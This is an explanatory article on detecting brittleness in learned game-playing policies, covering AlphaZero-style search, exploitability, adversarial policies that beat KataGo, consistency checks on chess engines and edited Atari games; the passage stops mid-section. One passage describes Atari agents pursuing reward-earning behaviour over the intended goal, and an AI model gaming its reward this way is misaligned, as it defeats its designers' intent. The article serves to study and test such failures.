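# Brittleness of learned game-playing policies and how to detect it

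## Game-playing policies and what it means for one to be brittle

A game-playing policy is a function that takes the current situation in a game and returns a move, or a probability for each possible move. For decades programmers wrote the important parts by hand. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible continuations and scored them with a formula people had designed. In many of today's strongest programs, a neural network learns the policy from experience, without anyone writing down its rules. The turning point was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the professional player Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) reports that experts had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

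A policy is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but fails after a change that makes the task no harder, or against a generally weak opponent. A network can achieve an excellent record by learning something true about the game or by learning simple rules that happen to hold in the games it trained on, so results alone seldom show whether its policy is brittle.

### Three ways of learning to play

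In reinforcement learning from score, the agent (the program that acts) receives the screen or board as input, makes a move, and collects a reward, such as the points it has just won. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. Some algorithms do this directly, while others train the network to predict the future score of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. Neither method checks why an action worked. Atari video games are a common testing ground, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that had trained on 200 million frames.

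The best-known method for board games combines self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, with search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The standard example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero uses one network that takes in the position and has two outputs, a policy head and a value head. The policy head gives a list **p** of move probabilities. The value head gives a value estimate *v*, a single number that predicts the game's result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

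Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each pass starts from the present position and walks down the tree. At every position *s* it takes the move *a* with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

in the notation of Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*. Q is the average value estimate of the positions that the search has reached through that move, and P is the policy head's probability for it. N(s,a) counts how often the search has already taken the move, N(s) counts how often it has passed through the position, and c sets how readily it explores. When the walk arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it and the result feeds into the averages along the path.

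Each such pass is called a visit, and visits per move are the usual measure of how much a program searches. AlphaZero's chess training used 800 visits per move, according to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021). Without search, the program chooses moves directly from its policy head, which shows how well the network plays on its own.

After the game, training pulls the value head towards the actual result *z* and the policy head towards **π**, the share of visits that each move received. The quantity it minimises is

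(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + k‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages large network parameters θ. Search usually finds better moves than the policy head does alone, so the head learns from a player somewhat stronger than itself, and the improved head then makes the next search stronger. David Wu, who created the open-source Go program KataGo, explains this feedback loop in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

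A policy can also learn by imitation, from records of games that others have played. The network receives a position from the record and must predict the next move, and training raises the probability of whatever the player chose. AlphaGo began this way, with human games, and later versions dropped the records in favour of self-play. Imitation needs no opponent and no score, but the policy takes over the habits of the recorded players, bad ones included. (AlphaZero's policy head is an imitator too. The player it copies is its own search.)

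### How training comes to reward a shortcut

These methods all evaluate a policy only on the situations that come up in training, so any rule that gives the right answer in those situations gets a perfect score. Many such rules are heuristics, which are simple decision rules that work in many situations but aren't correct in general.

Wu gives an example from Go. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group of stones, and a group with two real eyes is safe from capture. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls two or more of the four points diagonal to it. This rule fails for a group that loops round and connects to itself. Such groups are very rare in training games, and Wu attributes the network's errors on them to extrapolation from ordinary groups.

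A shortcut is a riskier kind of heuristic because it relies on a cue that merely accompanied success during training. In the Atari game Pong, for example, agents learn to rely on the opponent's paddle, whose height closely follows the ball's. Policies trained by imitation can learn shortcuts too. If the strong players in a set of game records tend to exchange pieces once they are ahead, a network can learn to predict the exchange from the lead without learning anything about when an exchange is safe.

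Self-play corrects the bad habits that come up in games, because the opponent improves along with the agent and learns to exploit them, but it can leave both copies avoiding a strong move. Suppose that c = 1 in the search formula and that the policy head gives a strong move a probability of only 0.001, while a mediocre rival has a probability of 0.9 and an average value of 0.1. An untried move starts with Q = 0. After 800 visits to the rival, the strong move scores 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03, against about 0.13 for the rival, so the search ends without trying the strong move. Because the move received no visits, training lowers its probability further, and self-play produces no games that could show that the move is strong.

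AlphaZero encourages some exploration by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search and by drawing some of its moves at random, in proportion to how often the search visited them. But Trudeau and Bowling point out that the random draws occur only in the first few moves and that every game begins from the initial position, so positions deep in the game get little exploration. Resignation makes these positions rarer still. In the training run that *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes, a resignation rule applied to 80% of games and ended them once the value estimate put the expected score at 5% or less. If the value head wrongly rates a position as lost, few games continue to a result that would correct the estimate.

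Starting training games from other positions gives some idea of what ordinary self-play leaves out. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a strong 9×9 Go model that had almost stopped improving and continued its training, with some games starting from positions where its evaluations had differed most from the eventual result. The model's win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. It did not improve with more ordinary training, or with restarts from past positions chosen without regard to error.

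An earlier, less formal trial used a single Go problem, number 120 in a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider the problem the hardest ever composed, and Go programs had missed many of its key moves. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo learned to play the problem well overall after a week in which about 70% of its self-play games started from positions within it, with no information about the right moves. The trial had no controlled comparison, but the result suggests that the network could learn such shapes and had not encountered them in training.

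Some recent programs vary the starting positions of their training games from the outset. The one in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half its games after up to eight random moves. It starts the other half from archived positions where possible, then follows a branch not played in the earlier game.

### One pile, three policies

A perfect record can hide a policy's weaknesses, as a small invented game shows. Two players take turns removing one, two or three objects from a single pile, and whoever takes the last object wins.

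Working backwards from the end of the game shows how to win. A player who faces 1, 2 or 3 objects takes them all and wins. A player who faces 4 has to leave 1, 2 or 3, and loses. A player who faces 5, 6 or 7 can win by leaving 4, but every move from 8 leaves 5, 6 or 7, which loses. This pattern continues indefinitely, so the winning method is to leave a multiple of 4, and a player who already faces a multiple of 4 loses if the opponent plays correctly.

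Now compare three policies for this game:

- The memorised table lists a correct move for every pile from 1 to 20 and contains nothing else.
- The rule is "leave a multiple of 4". This policy divides the size of the pile by 4 and takes the remainder.
- The binary reader writes the size of the pile in binary and takes the number that the last two digits spell. Eighteen is 10010, which ends in 10, the binary for 2. So it takes 2 and leaves 16.

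When the pile is a multiple of 4, every move loses, and all three policies take one object. They therefore make the same moves on all piles of up to 20 objects, and a tournament of any length on those piles would give them equal scores.

When a game starts with one extra object, at 21, the table no longer matches the other two policies. The rule takes 1 and leaves 20. The binary reader also takes 1, because 21 is 10101 in binary, which ends in 01. The table only memorised moves, so it has no entry for 21 and must guess, and two of the three possible moves lose. For the table, a pile of 21 is out-of-distribution, meaning that the training data contained few or no examples of that kind.

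If players can instead take up to four from the small piles, the same backward reasoning makes the target a multiple of 5. From a pile of 6, the right move is to take 1. All three policies take 2, and the opponent removes the remaining 4 and wins. Under the new limit, the player to move can win from 16 of the pile sizes up to 20, but the three policies find the winning move for only four of them: 1, 2, 3 and, by luck, 16.

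| Policy | Piles 1–20, take up to 3 | Pile of 21, take up to 3 | Piles 1–20, take up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | Perfect | Guesses; two moves in three lose | Fails |
| "Leave a multiple of 4" | Perfect | Correct | Fails |
| Last two binary digits | Perfect | Correct | Fails |

Someone who ran only the last of these tests would see three failures and might put them all down to memorisation. For two of the policies that would be a mistake. The rule contains the right principle with one number fixed in it: replace the 4 with a 5 and it plays the new game perfectly. Besides, none of the policies receives the limit as an input, so none of them could have responded to the change. (The word "brittle" is therefore incomplete until one adds the change in question. The rule is robust to larger piles and brittle under a new limit.)

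With the binary reader, an investigator could make the opposite error and mistake a sound policy for a brittle one. Its moves depend on the last two binary digits of the pile size. Those digits give the remainder on division by 4 for a pile of any size, so the policy is sound as long as the limit stays at three. But someone who found this dependence inside a network might think it was an accident of how the computer stores numbers and had lined up with winning only by chance. The digits are a simple example of an unfamiliar representation, meaning information inside a network that supports sound play but matches no concept people readily recognise.

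The rule and the binary reader also agree in every position, whether there are 21 objects or 21 million, and they make the same mistakes when the limit changes. They can be told apart only by looking at how each one computes its move, not by any record of their moves. The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to adapt them, because no fixed number of final binary digits gives the remainder on division by 5.

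### Average case and worst case

Real networks show the same gap between winning and playing correctly, and the clearest measurements come from games with a known solution. Nim is a relative of the pile game in which a player may take any number of objects from one of several heaps, and an exact formula identifies the winning moves. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim and judged them by two standards. A "champion" gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position, while an "expert" finds the best move in every legal position.

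On small boards, their agents nearly met the first standard but fell well short of the second. With five heaps, the policy head gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%. In a later position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4% to a losing move. Search did not correct this error. Of more than four million visits, only about nine (0.00021%) went to the only winning move. With seven heaps, the policy head picked optimal moves barely more often than chance.

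Poor coverage does not explain all of this. Zhou and Riis repeated the five-heap training with a lookup table in place of the network. The game has only 3,840 positions, and the table, which memorises them, picked the best move about twice as often as the network had. They conclude that the network had trouble with the winning formula itself, which depends on whether certain counts are odd or even. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) concludes more broadly that systems can do well in common cases and remain brittle in rare but important ones.

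Connect Four, another solved game, allows a similar check. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found that 78.5% of an AlphaZero agent's moves in games against itself matched those of a perfect solver, compared with 58.9% in positions they generated with random moves. The second figure is based on only 56 positions, and the solver's scores favour quick wins, so some mismatches may be slower wins rather than blunders. One would still expect such a drop from a policy trained mainly on its own games. But the first mismatch came, on average, within the first two moves of the game, which the agent sees constantly in training, so here too coverage is only part of the explanation.

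Behind these comparisons stands the distinction between average-case and worst-case performance. Average-case performance is the expected result over some range of positions and opponents. Worst-case performance is the result against whatever suits the policy least. For a fixed policy *π* in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the usual worst-case measure is exploitability:

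exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − u*.

Here u(π′, π) is the expected result that an opponent π′ gets against π, and u* is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent gains against the policy than it would against perfect play.

The memorised table shows how much the two measures can differ. When it moves first against a perfect opponent, and the starting pile is equally likely to be any size from 1 to 21, it loses winnable games only when the pile starts at 21. It loses two-thirds of those games, or about 3% of all games, which few people would notice in a win rate. If every game starts at 21, it still loses two-thirds of them to the same opponent, while a perfect first player would lose none. Its exploitability in that game, measured in probability of winning, is therefore two-thirds.

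Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has roughly 10^172 possible positions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that an idealised form of self-play provably converges to a policy with zero exploitability, but this guarantee does not carry over to real training runs. KataGo's average play is so strong that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo took a two-stone head start in a three-game exhibition in 2026 and won two of the games, as Lantz recounts in *Go Lives*. Yet Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Any such opponent sets a lower bound on exploitability. Failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have missed it.

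## Stating the claim to be tested and running the first checks

An investigation begins with a claim that specifies the situations, the opponents, the amount of search and the result that would refute it. No test can refute the claim that an agent understands a game, because it doesn't specify what would count as a failure. In the pile game, a testable claim might be that a policy leaves a multiple of 4 whenever it can, from any pile of up to 1,000. A single exception would refute this. For a chess program, the claim might be that it loses fewer than 1% of its games against a particular engine, with 400 visits per move and openings drawn at random from master games. Writing down the refuting result before the first game helps, because it is easy to dismiss a loss afterwards as the result of a freak position.

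The claim should state how much search the agent uses, because this can change the test result. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real Go games and added one or two stones that don't affect the outcome. With two such stones, they could mislead networks more than 90% of the time when the networks played without search. In 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games they tried, they found a position that led KataGo to play a losing move when it used 50 visits per move. More search generally made such positions harder to find.

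An investigator should also state whether the claim concerns the agent's moves or its value estimates, because an agent can play correctly and still misjudge positions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) reports a check of AlphaZero on every tic-tac-toe position, which is feasible because the game has so few. The program learned to play optimally, yet in some positions its policy head chose a winning move while its value head predicted a loss.

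### Rival explanations of a failure

When an agent fails after a change to the game, brittleness is only one possible reason. Each explanation below has a control, a further test that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | The change made the game more difficult for any player | Have people, or an agent trained on the changed game, play both versions |
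| Unreadable input | The network cannot make out the position | Check whether it can still locate the pieces; alter the display in a way that has no bearing on play |
| Missing skill | The agent never learned something that the situation requires | Test the same skill in otherwise familiar situations |
| Shortcut | The agent relied on a cue that the change removed | Change only the cue and leave everything else alone |
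| Wrong goal | The agent plays competently towards something else | Separate the two goals and record which one it reaches |

Suppose an agent trained on Pong starts to miss the ball once the investigator hides the opponent's paddle. The ball moves as before, and people who play both versions can confirm that the game is no harder. The blank patch itself might disrupt a network that has never seen one, so the investigator also tries hiding something of the same size that doesn't matter to play. If the agent still returns the ball, the investigator then shows the paddle again but moves it independently of the ball. An agent that relies on the paddle will now follow it to the wrong place. If the agent misses steep shots because it never learned to return them, it will miss them in the original game too.

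In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still plays skilfully in new conditions but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. A low score cannot distinguish this from a lack of skill, so the investigator has to record what the agent did instead of pursuing the intended goal. In the Atari game Kangaroo, for example, a mother kangaroo should rescue her child, but Blüml and colleagues report that agents put fighting her enemies first. Punching enemies also earns points, so these agents may be pursuing what their training rewarded.

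Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well. They adapt this rule from Morgan's Canon in animal psychology and illustrate it with rats that seemed to tell colours apart by sight but were using smell. The rule guards against overrating an agent, but a tester can also underrate one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* distinguishes performance from competence, since an agent may have an ability and still do badly because of how the tester presents the task.

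### Standards of comparison

A score on a changed game means little without a baseline. People are the natural standard for whether a change made the game harder, and Blüml and colleagues used them this way for Atari. People are a poor standard for judging individual moves by a program that plays better than they do, although even a weak player can recognise a gross blunder. Lan and colleagues showed their altered Go positions to amateurs, who confirmed that the program's move was obviously inferior in 90% of the examples. The amateurs could not verify the errors that the automatic search had reported in the other 10%.

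Where an exact solution exists, it shows whether a move is correct. Chess has endgame tablebases, which store the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts them with ordinary engines, which produce strong moves for any position but usually can't guarantee that those moves are optimal. Testers can also build a position whose solution is known from another field. Zhou and Riis set up a chess position that works like a small game of Nim, so the winning move can be worked out from Nim theory, and the chess program Leela Chess Zero struggled with it.

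For most positions in chess and Go, the best available referee is a stronger engine, and a careful investigator tests the referee first. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) does this for Stockfish, a leading chess engine, by comparing its moves with the known solutions of 1,000 puzzles at several time limits and search depths. (Depth is the number of single moves, by either side, that the engine looks ahead.)

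A program used to check an agent's play may share the agent's mistakes if the two are similar. Lan and colleagues used a strong Go program with 800 visits per move to confirm that the stones they added to the board made no difference to the game. Because the stones could mislead this program too, the researchers also made it consider the move it had preferred on the original board.

Another standard of comparison is a new agent trained on the changed game for as long as the old one trained on the original. If the two agents do equally well, each on its own game, the change did not make the game harder to learn. In the pile game, a new memorised table could play the version with a limit of four perfectly, so the old table doesn't fail because the game is harder. But the new agent's success doesn't show that the old agent should have coped without retraining. That depends on whether the original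 game contained enough information to prepare it for the change.

Scores also need a correction for random play. Suppose an agent earns 900 points in the original game and 500 in the changed one, a fall of 44%. If random moves earn 100 points in the original and 400 in the changed version, the agent's margin over random play has fallen from 800 to 100, or by 87.5%. A change can also lower every player's score and make a sound agent look brittle. Blüml and colleagues therefore measured random play separately on the original and changed games.

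The same correction matters in multiple-choice tests. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on Go problems, sometimes with four candidate moves to choose from and sometimes with none. One model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 52.0% of the easy problems with candidates and 27.8% without. On the medium problems it scored 28.4% with candidates, where guessing would give 25%, so it would be misleading to summarize that result as "the model can solve Go problems".

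### How many games are enough

A run of games without a failure sets a limit on how often the agent fails, and the limit is looser than many people expect. If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of games, and the games are independent, the chance of *n* games without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 5.8% for 50 clean games. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 clean games. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the approximation 3/n for samples of more than 30. An agent that fails in one game in 20 has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 games without a failure. A single failure in the 50 would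 raise the bound to about 9.1%.

The calculation assumes that the games are independent, which can easily be false without anyone noticing. If the agent and its opponent always choose the same move in the same position, 300 games from the standard start will all be identical. Randomizing the openings and switching sides help, but games that soon reach the same lines of play still provide less information than the same number of independent games.

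Even a correct bound covers only the kinds of opponents and positions that the investigator sampled. Three hundred games without a failure against ordinary strong programs don't measure exploitability. Games from the usual starting position, however many, cannot bound the failure rate in positions that the agent avoids.

### Looking for rare failures

Random testing soon becomes impractical for failures much rarer than 1%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a DeepMind paper (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), showed how much testing a directed search could save. Its agents either drove a simulated racing car, where hitting a wall counted as a failure, or kept a simulated human body on its feet, where a fall did. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance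 of seeing even one fall.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from given starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from its training, when earlier versions had failed often. They then drew many random starts, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Finding a failure typically took 5 episodes instead of 1,000 for the car and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid. When the reduction was calculated separately for each agent, the median was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

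A tester who searches for failures will find more of them than an ordinary user would, so the raw failure count overstates the failure rate. The tester can correct for this by weighting each result. If the tester chooses some type of start ten times as often as it would normally occur, each failure from it counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

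The method works only if earlier versions of the agent failed in ways related to the final version's failures. This seriously limits its use on policies trained by self-play, because if no copy ever exploited a weakness, the training records contain no failures from which to predict it. Repeating the starts that caused failures in training is even less reliable. For one of the humanoid agents, doing this found no failures, although the agent could still fall from other starts.

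### Contradictions that need no stronger player

A tester can also prove that an agent has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board changes nothing that matters, so the position has the same true value *t* before and after. Suppose that the agent gives the two versions the values v₁ and v₂. Then

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ |v₁ − t| + |v₂ − t|,

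so at least one of the two estimates is wrong by at least half the difference between them. The contradiction doesn't show which one. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and they use it when nobody can say what the correct output is.

Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. A program that rates every position as a draw passes the rotation check, and a network trained on mirrored copies of every game may make the same mistakes in both orientations.

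Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per evaluation. They rotated and reflected boards without pawns. They exchanged the positions of White and Black. They compared evaluations before and after a forced move, where the player had only one legal option, and before and after Leela's own recommended move. On a scale from −1 to +1, the evaluations differed as follows:

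| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black exchanged | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 is still about 180 positions. The rows are not directly comparable. For rotations and reflections, Fluri and colleagues generated artificial positions and took the largest difference across seven transformed boards, which gives more opportunities for a mismatch than a single pair does. The other rows come from recorded games. A contradiction can matter in play. In one of those games, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but its estimate fell to zero after the move it recommended for Black, because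 that move allowed a checkmate.

More search helped, but eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Here too, a directed search found more than random sampling did. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the best results. With 1,600 visits, the first run raised the share of positions with a difference above 0.75 from 0.01% to 0.09%, even though small differences became less common.

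Passing one check is also poor evidence about the others. In a separate experiment on forecasting, Fluri and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-4 in a way that reduced its serious failures on one consistency check from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on another rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### When the search causes the contradiction

A contradiction proves an error, but it does not prove that the network learned a bad heuristic. For example, *Metamorphic testing of chess engines* (Méndez, Benito-Parejo and colleagues, 2023) compared Stockfish's evaluations of related positions, using a set of more than 40,000, and found appreciable deviations for every relation tested. These were treated as signs of possible faults in the program.

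Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) first reproduced the result in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*. At the original search depth of 10, about 10.5% of positions failed the check that exchanges White and Black, even with the most lenient thresholds. Deeper search alone did not help on the original positions, many of which were random or came from chess problems, and this check failed more often. On 21,000 positions from real online games, however, contradictions at depth 20 almost disappeared once the permitted difference exceeded 30 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). For each of 200 sampled realistic positions, the evaluations agreed beyond some depth.

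Martin and colleagues traced much of the problem to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. The engine skips lines that its earlier results have made irrelevant, so the order affects which lines it examines, and reflecting the board changes that order. When they forced Stockfish to consider corresponding moves in the same order, more than 95% of the differences on random positions at depth 10 vanished. They call the behaviour a feature of the search, not a bug.

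That explanation is convincing at depth 10 but less complete at depth 20, where the same change removed only about 10% of the differences on random positions and 5% on positions from real games. It accounts for about half if remaining differences of less than 0.4 pawns are ignored. Still, it would have been a mistake to blame the original contradictions on a faulty evaluation function. Repeating the check with several amounts of search, including none, controls for the effect of search. A value head that evaluates each board once doesn't depend on the order in which moves are searched, so any contradiction there must come from the network.

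### When the agent cannot read the board

The worst failures of a symmetry check may have another cause. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six language models from late 2025 pairs of chess positions that should receive equal or opposite scores, with 500 pairs for each transformation. Each board was given as a line of text in standard chess notation. Hu and colleagues counted a pair as consistent if the scores matched to within 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a bishop or knight. When they rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs.

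The prompt allowed the models to withhold a score if a position was illegal, and they did so for 1,367 of the rotated boards, compared with 355 of the same boards before rotation. In 818 of those answers, the model said that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one king of each colour. Many of the failures therefore began with misreading the text, before any chess judgement was needed, so they do not by themselves show that the models had memorised familiar patterns and had no general grasp of the board.

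The averages left out much of this because they covered only rotated pairs in which the model gave two ordinary scores. That was 366 of the 500 pairs for GPT-5.1 and 32 for DeepSeek Chat. GPT-5.1 had the largest average gap between rotated pairs, at 2,531 centipawns, while DeepSeek Chat's was only 997. But across all 500 pairs, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 2.8% and DeepSeek Chat on 1.6%. An investigator who drops refusals and extreme answers can therefore make the less consistent model look better.

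Some pairs are weaker proof of error because their two positions are not strictly equivalent. Hu and colleagues made the positions by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, and in 223 of the 500 pairs the original still allowed castling but the rotated version did not. Stockfish still scored the two positions in each of these pairs within 80 centipawns of each other. Describing the rotated boards in words would control more directly for unreadable input, but Hu and colleagues tried such descriptions only on ordinary positions from real games. There, the models' scores for the two formats were consistent in 54.2% to 97.4% of pairs.

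## Changing a video game the agent already plays well

Video games suit tests for shortcuts because an investigator can often change one feature and leave the rest alone. The edited version should break the link between a suspected cue and success, yet be no harder for anyone who understood the original. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name a cue that the agent might rely on, and work out how an agent that relied on it would play.
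2. Edit the game so that the cue no longer goes with success, and watch the edited game to confirm that the edit works.
3. Check that the new version is no harder, by having people play both versions and by training a new agent on the changed one.
4. Run the old agent on both versions without further training, and subtract what random play scores on each.
5. Record what the agent does when it fails, as well as how many points it loses.

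Early tests on Atari games often skipped the third step. Blüml and colleagues report that Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed in 2018 that agents trained with DQN, an early deep-learning method for these games, could not handle more complex versions of the games. That same year, Zhang, Wu and Pineau changed the backgrounds. Failures like these may only mean that the agent adapts badly to a harder game or a more cluttered image.

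### Freezing the paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The game moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so an agent could return most shots by keeping its paddle level with its opponent's and ignoring the ball.

To test whether agents rely on the opponent's paddle, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, froze that paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. Heat maps of the screen can't answer this question, because they highlight both paddles and the ball. The source code of Atari games isn't public, so the researchers edited the console's memory while the game ran. Two memory cells, numbers 21 and 50, hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Only writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game ignores a new value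 in cell 50 and overwrites it at the next step. A tester who edited only cell 50 might see the agent's usual score and wrongly conclude that the agent didn't need the paddle.

At each step, the HackAtari program determines the ball's direction by comparing its current and previous positions. While the ball approaches the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height where it last hit the ball. Once the agent returns the shot, the opponent moves as usual. The ball's movement and all objects' colours and shapes stay the same.

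Blüml and colleagues ran a version of this test on agents trained with six algorithms. DQN, C51, i-DQN and MDQN learn to predict the future score, while PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how much each player's margin over random play changed.

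| Player | Original Pong | Frozen paddle | Change in margin over random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 | – |

Agents from five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing heavily. The performance of IMPALA's agents hardly changed, but they were weaker than most of the others to begin with. The human players were beginners who lost badly in both versions. They gained only three points, which looks like a large improvement because they started so close to random play, so their results are weak evidence that the frozen paddle leaves the game just as easy for a strong player.

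Retraining on the changed game gives better evidence. In the 2024 experiments, PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong scored 16.0 there and −12.6 against the frozen paddle. New PPO agents trained against the frozen paddle scored 18.1, so the algorithm could learn the changed game just as well.

The original agents clearly depended on the movement of the opponent's paddle, but their scores don't show how. They may have used its position to decide where to move, or they may have tracked the ball but failed because they had never seen it approach while the opponent stayed still. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent at a height of 40 and reaches the agent's side at a height of 90. An agent that follows the paddle's position will wait near 40 and miss by about 50, though it will still return flat shots. An agent that fails only because the situation is unfamiliar would have no particular tendency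 to wait near 40. An investigator could tell the two explanations apart by plotting the agent's position at each miss against the height of the frozen paddle.

### From one game to seventeen

By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 200 variations of over 30 games. Blüml and colleagues tested 32 of them, from 17 games, on agents that had trained only on the originals. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version. Every algorithm did much worse overall on the variations, often after changes that sound trivial. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Stopping all the cars cut DQN's score from 27 to 0 but raised human players' scores from about 18 to 36. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475.

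The study tested both agents and people on one variation of each of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half of its margin over random play in 10 of them. Based on the published scores, it held up in the other five, which were Pong, Freeway, Space Invaders, StarGunner and Asterix. In Asterix, where the variation replaces the hero with his friend Obelix, its score rose from about 3,500 to 240,000. Random play also scored more than nine times as much in that version, so part of the rise came from points being easier to earn.

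Testing on a single variation can give a misleading ranking of how robust algorithms are, because another variation can reverse it. When the cars in Freeway stopped, PPO fell from 31 crossings to about 8, while IMPALA went from 33 to 35. In a second variation, which stopped the cars at the edge, PPO rose to 39 and IMPALA fell to 11.

IMPALA's overall advantage is also hard to explain. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way it collects data and updates its policy may help, but IMPALA used a more complex network than the other algorithms, and they did not test these factors separately.

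### How people coped

The human study recruited players online and gave each one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes as a test, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Its appendix supports 128, the number left from 160 after the researchers excluded people who had not finished, had stopped playing or had reported technical problems. Each game had only eight or nine players.

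People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because everyone played the original first, although tiredness would have lowered their later scores. The players could also have had help that the agents lacked. For example, the sample information page for Freeway players included the fact that all the cars had stopped. Practice and extra information might explain a small improvement, but they are unlikely to explain why people's scores in Freeway doubled while several agents' scores fell to zero.

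People did worse after the change in the other two games, so their scores give no evidence that either game became simpler. One was Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. When the maze layout changed, people's average score fell from 997 to 674. Blüml and colleagues suspect fatigue, because most players had already got slightly worse between practice and the first test. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route that the new maze no longer offered, which would be a shortcut of their own. But people lost only a little over a third of their margin over random play, while the agents lost between 67% and 98% of theirs.

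The other exception was BankHeist, a game about robbing banks and escaping the police. The variation replaced two banks with police cars and changed the reward for a robbery to 50 points. Human scores fell from 269 to 242, and every agent scored 0. This is a poor test for shortcuts because it changes the targets, the danger and the reward at once. An agent may fail it only because it cannot escape a constant chase.

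### When failure on an easier game shows a shortcut

A game can become easier for people and harder for a learning algorithm. The 2024 HackAtari experiments show this because Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on each changed game:

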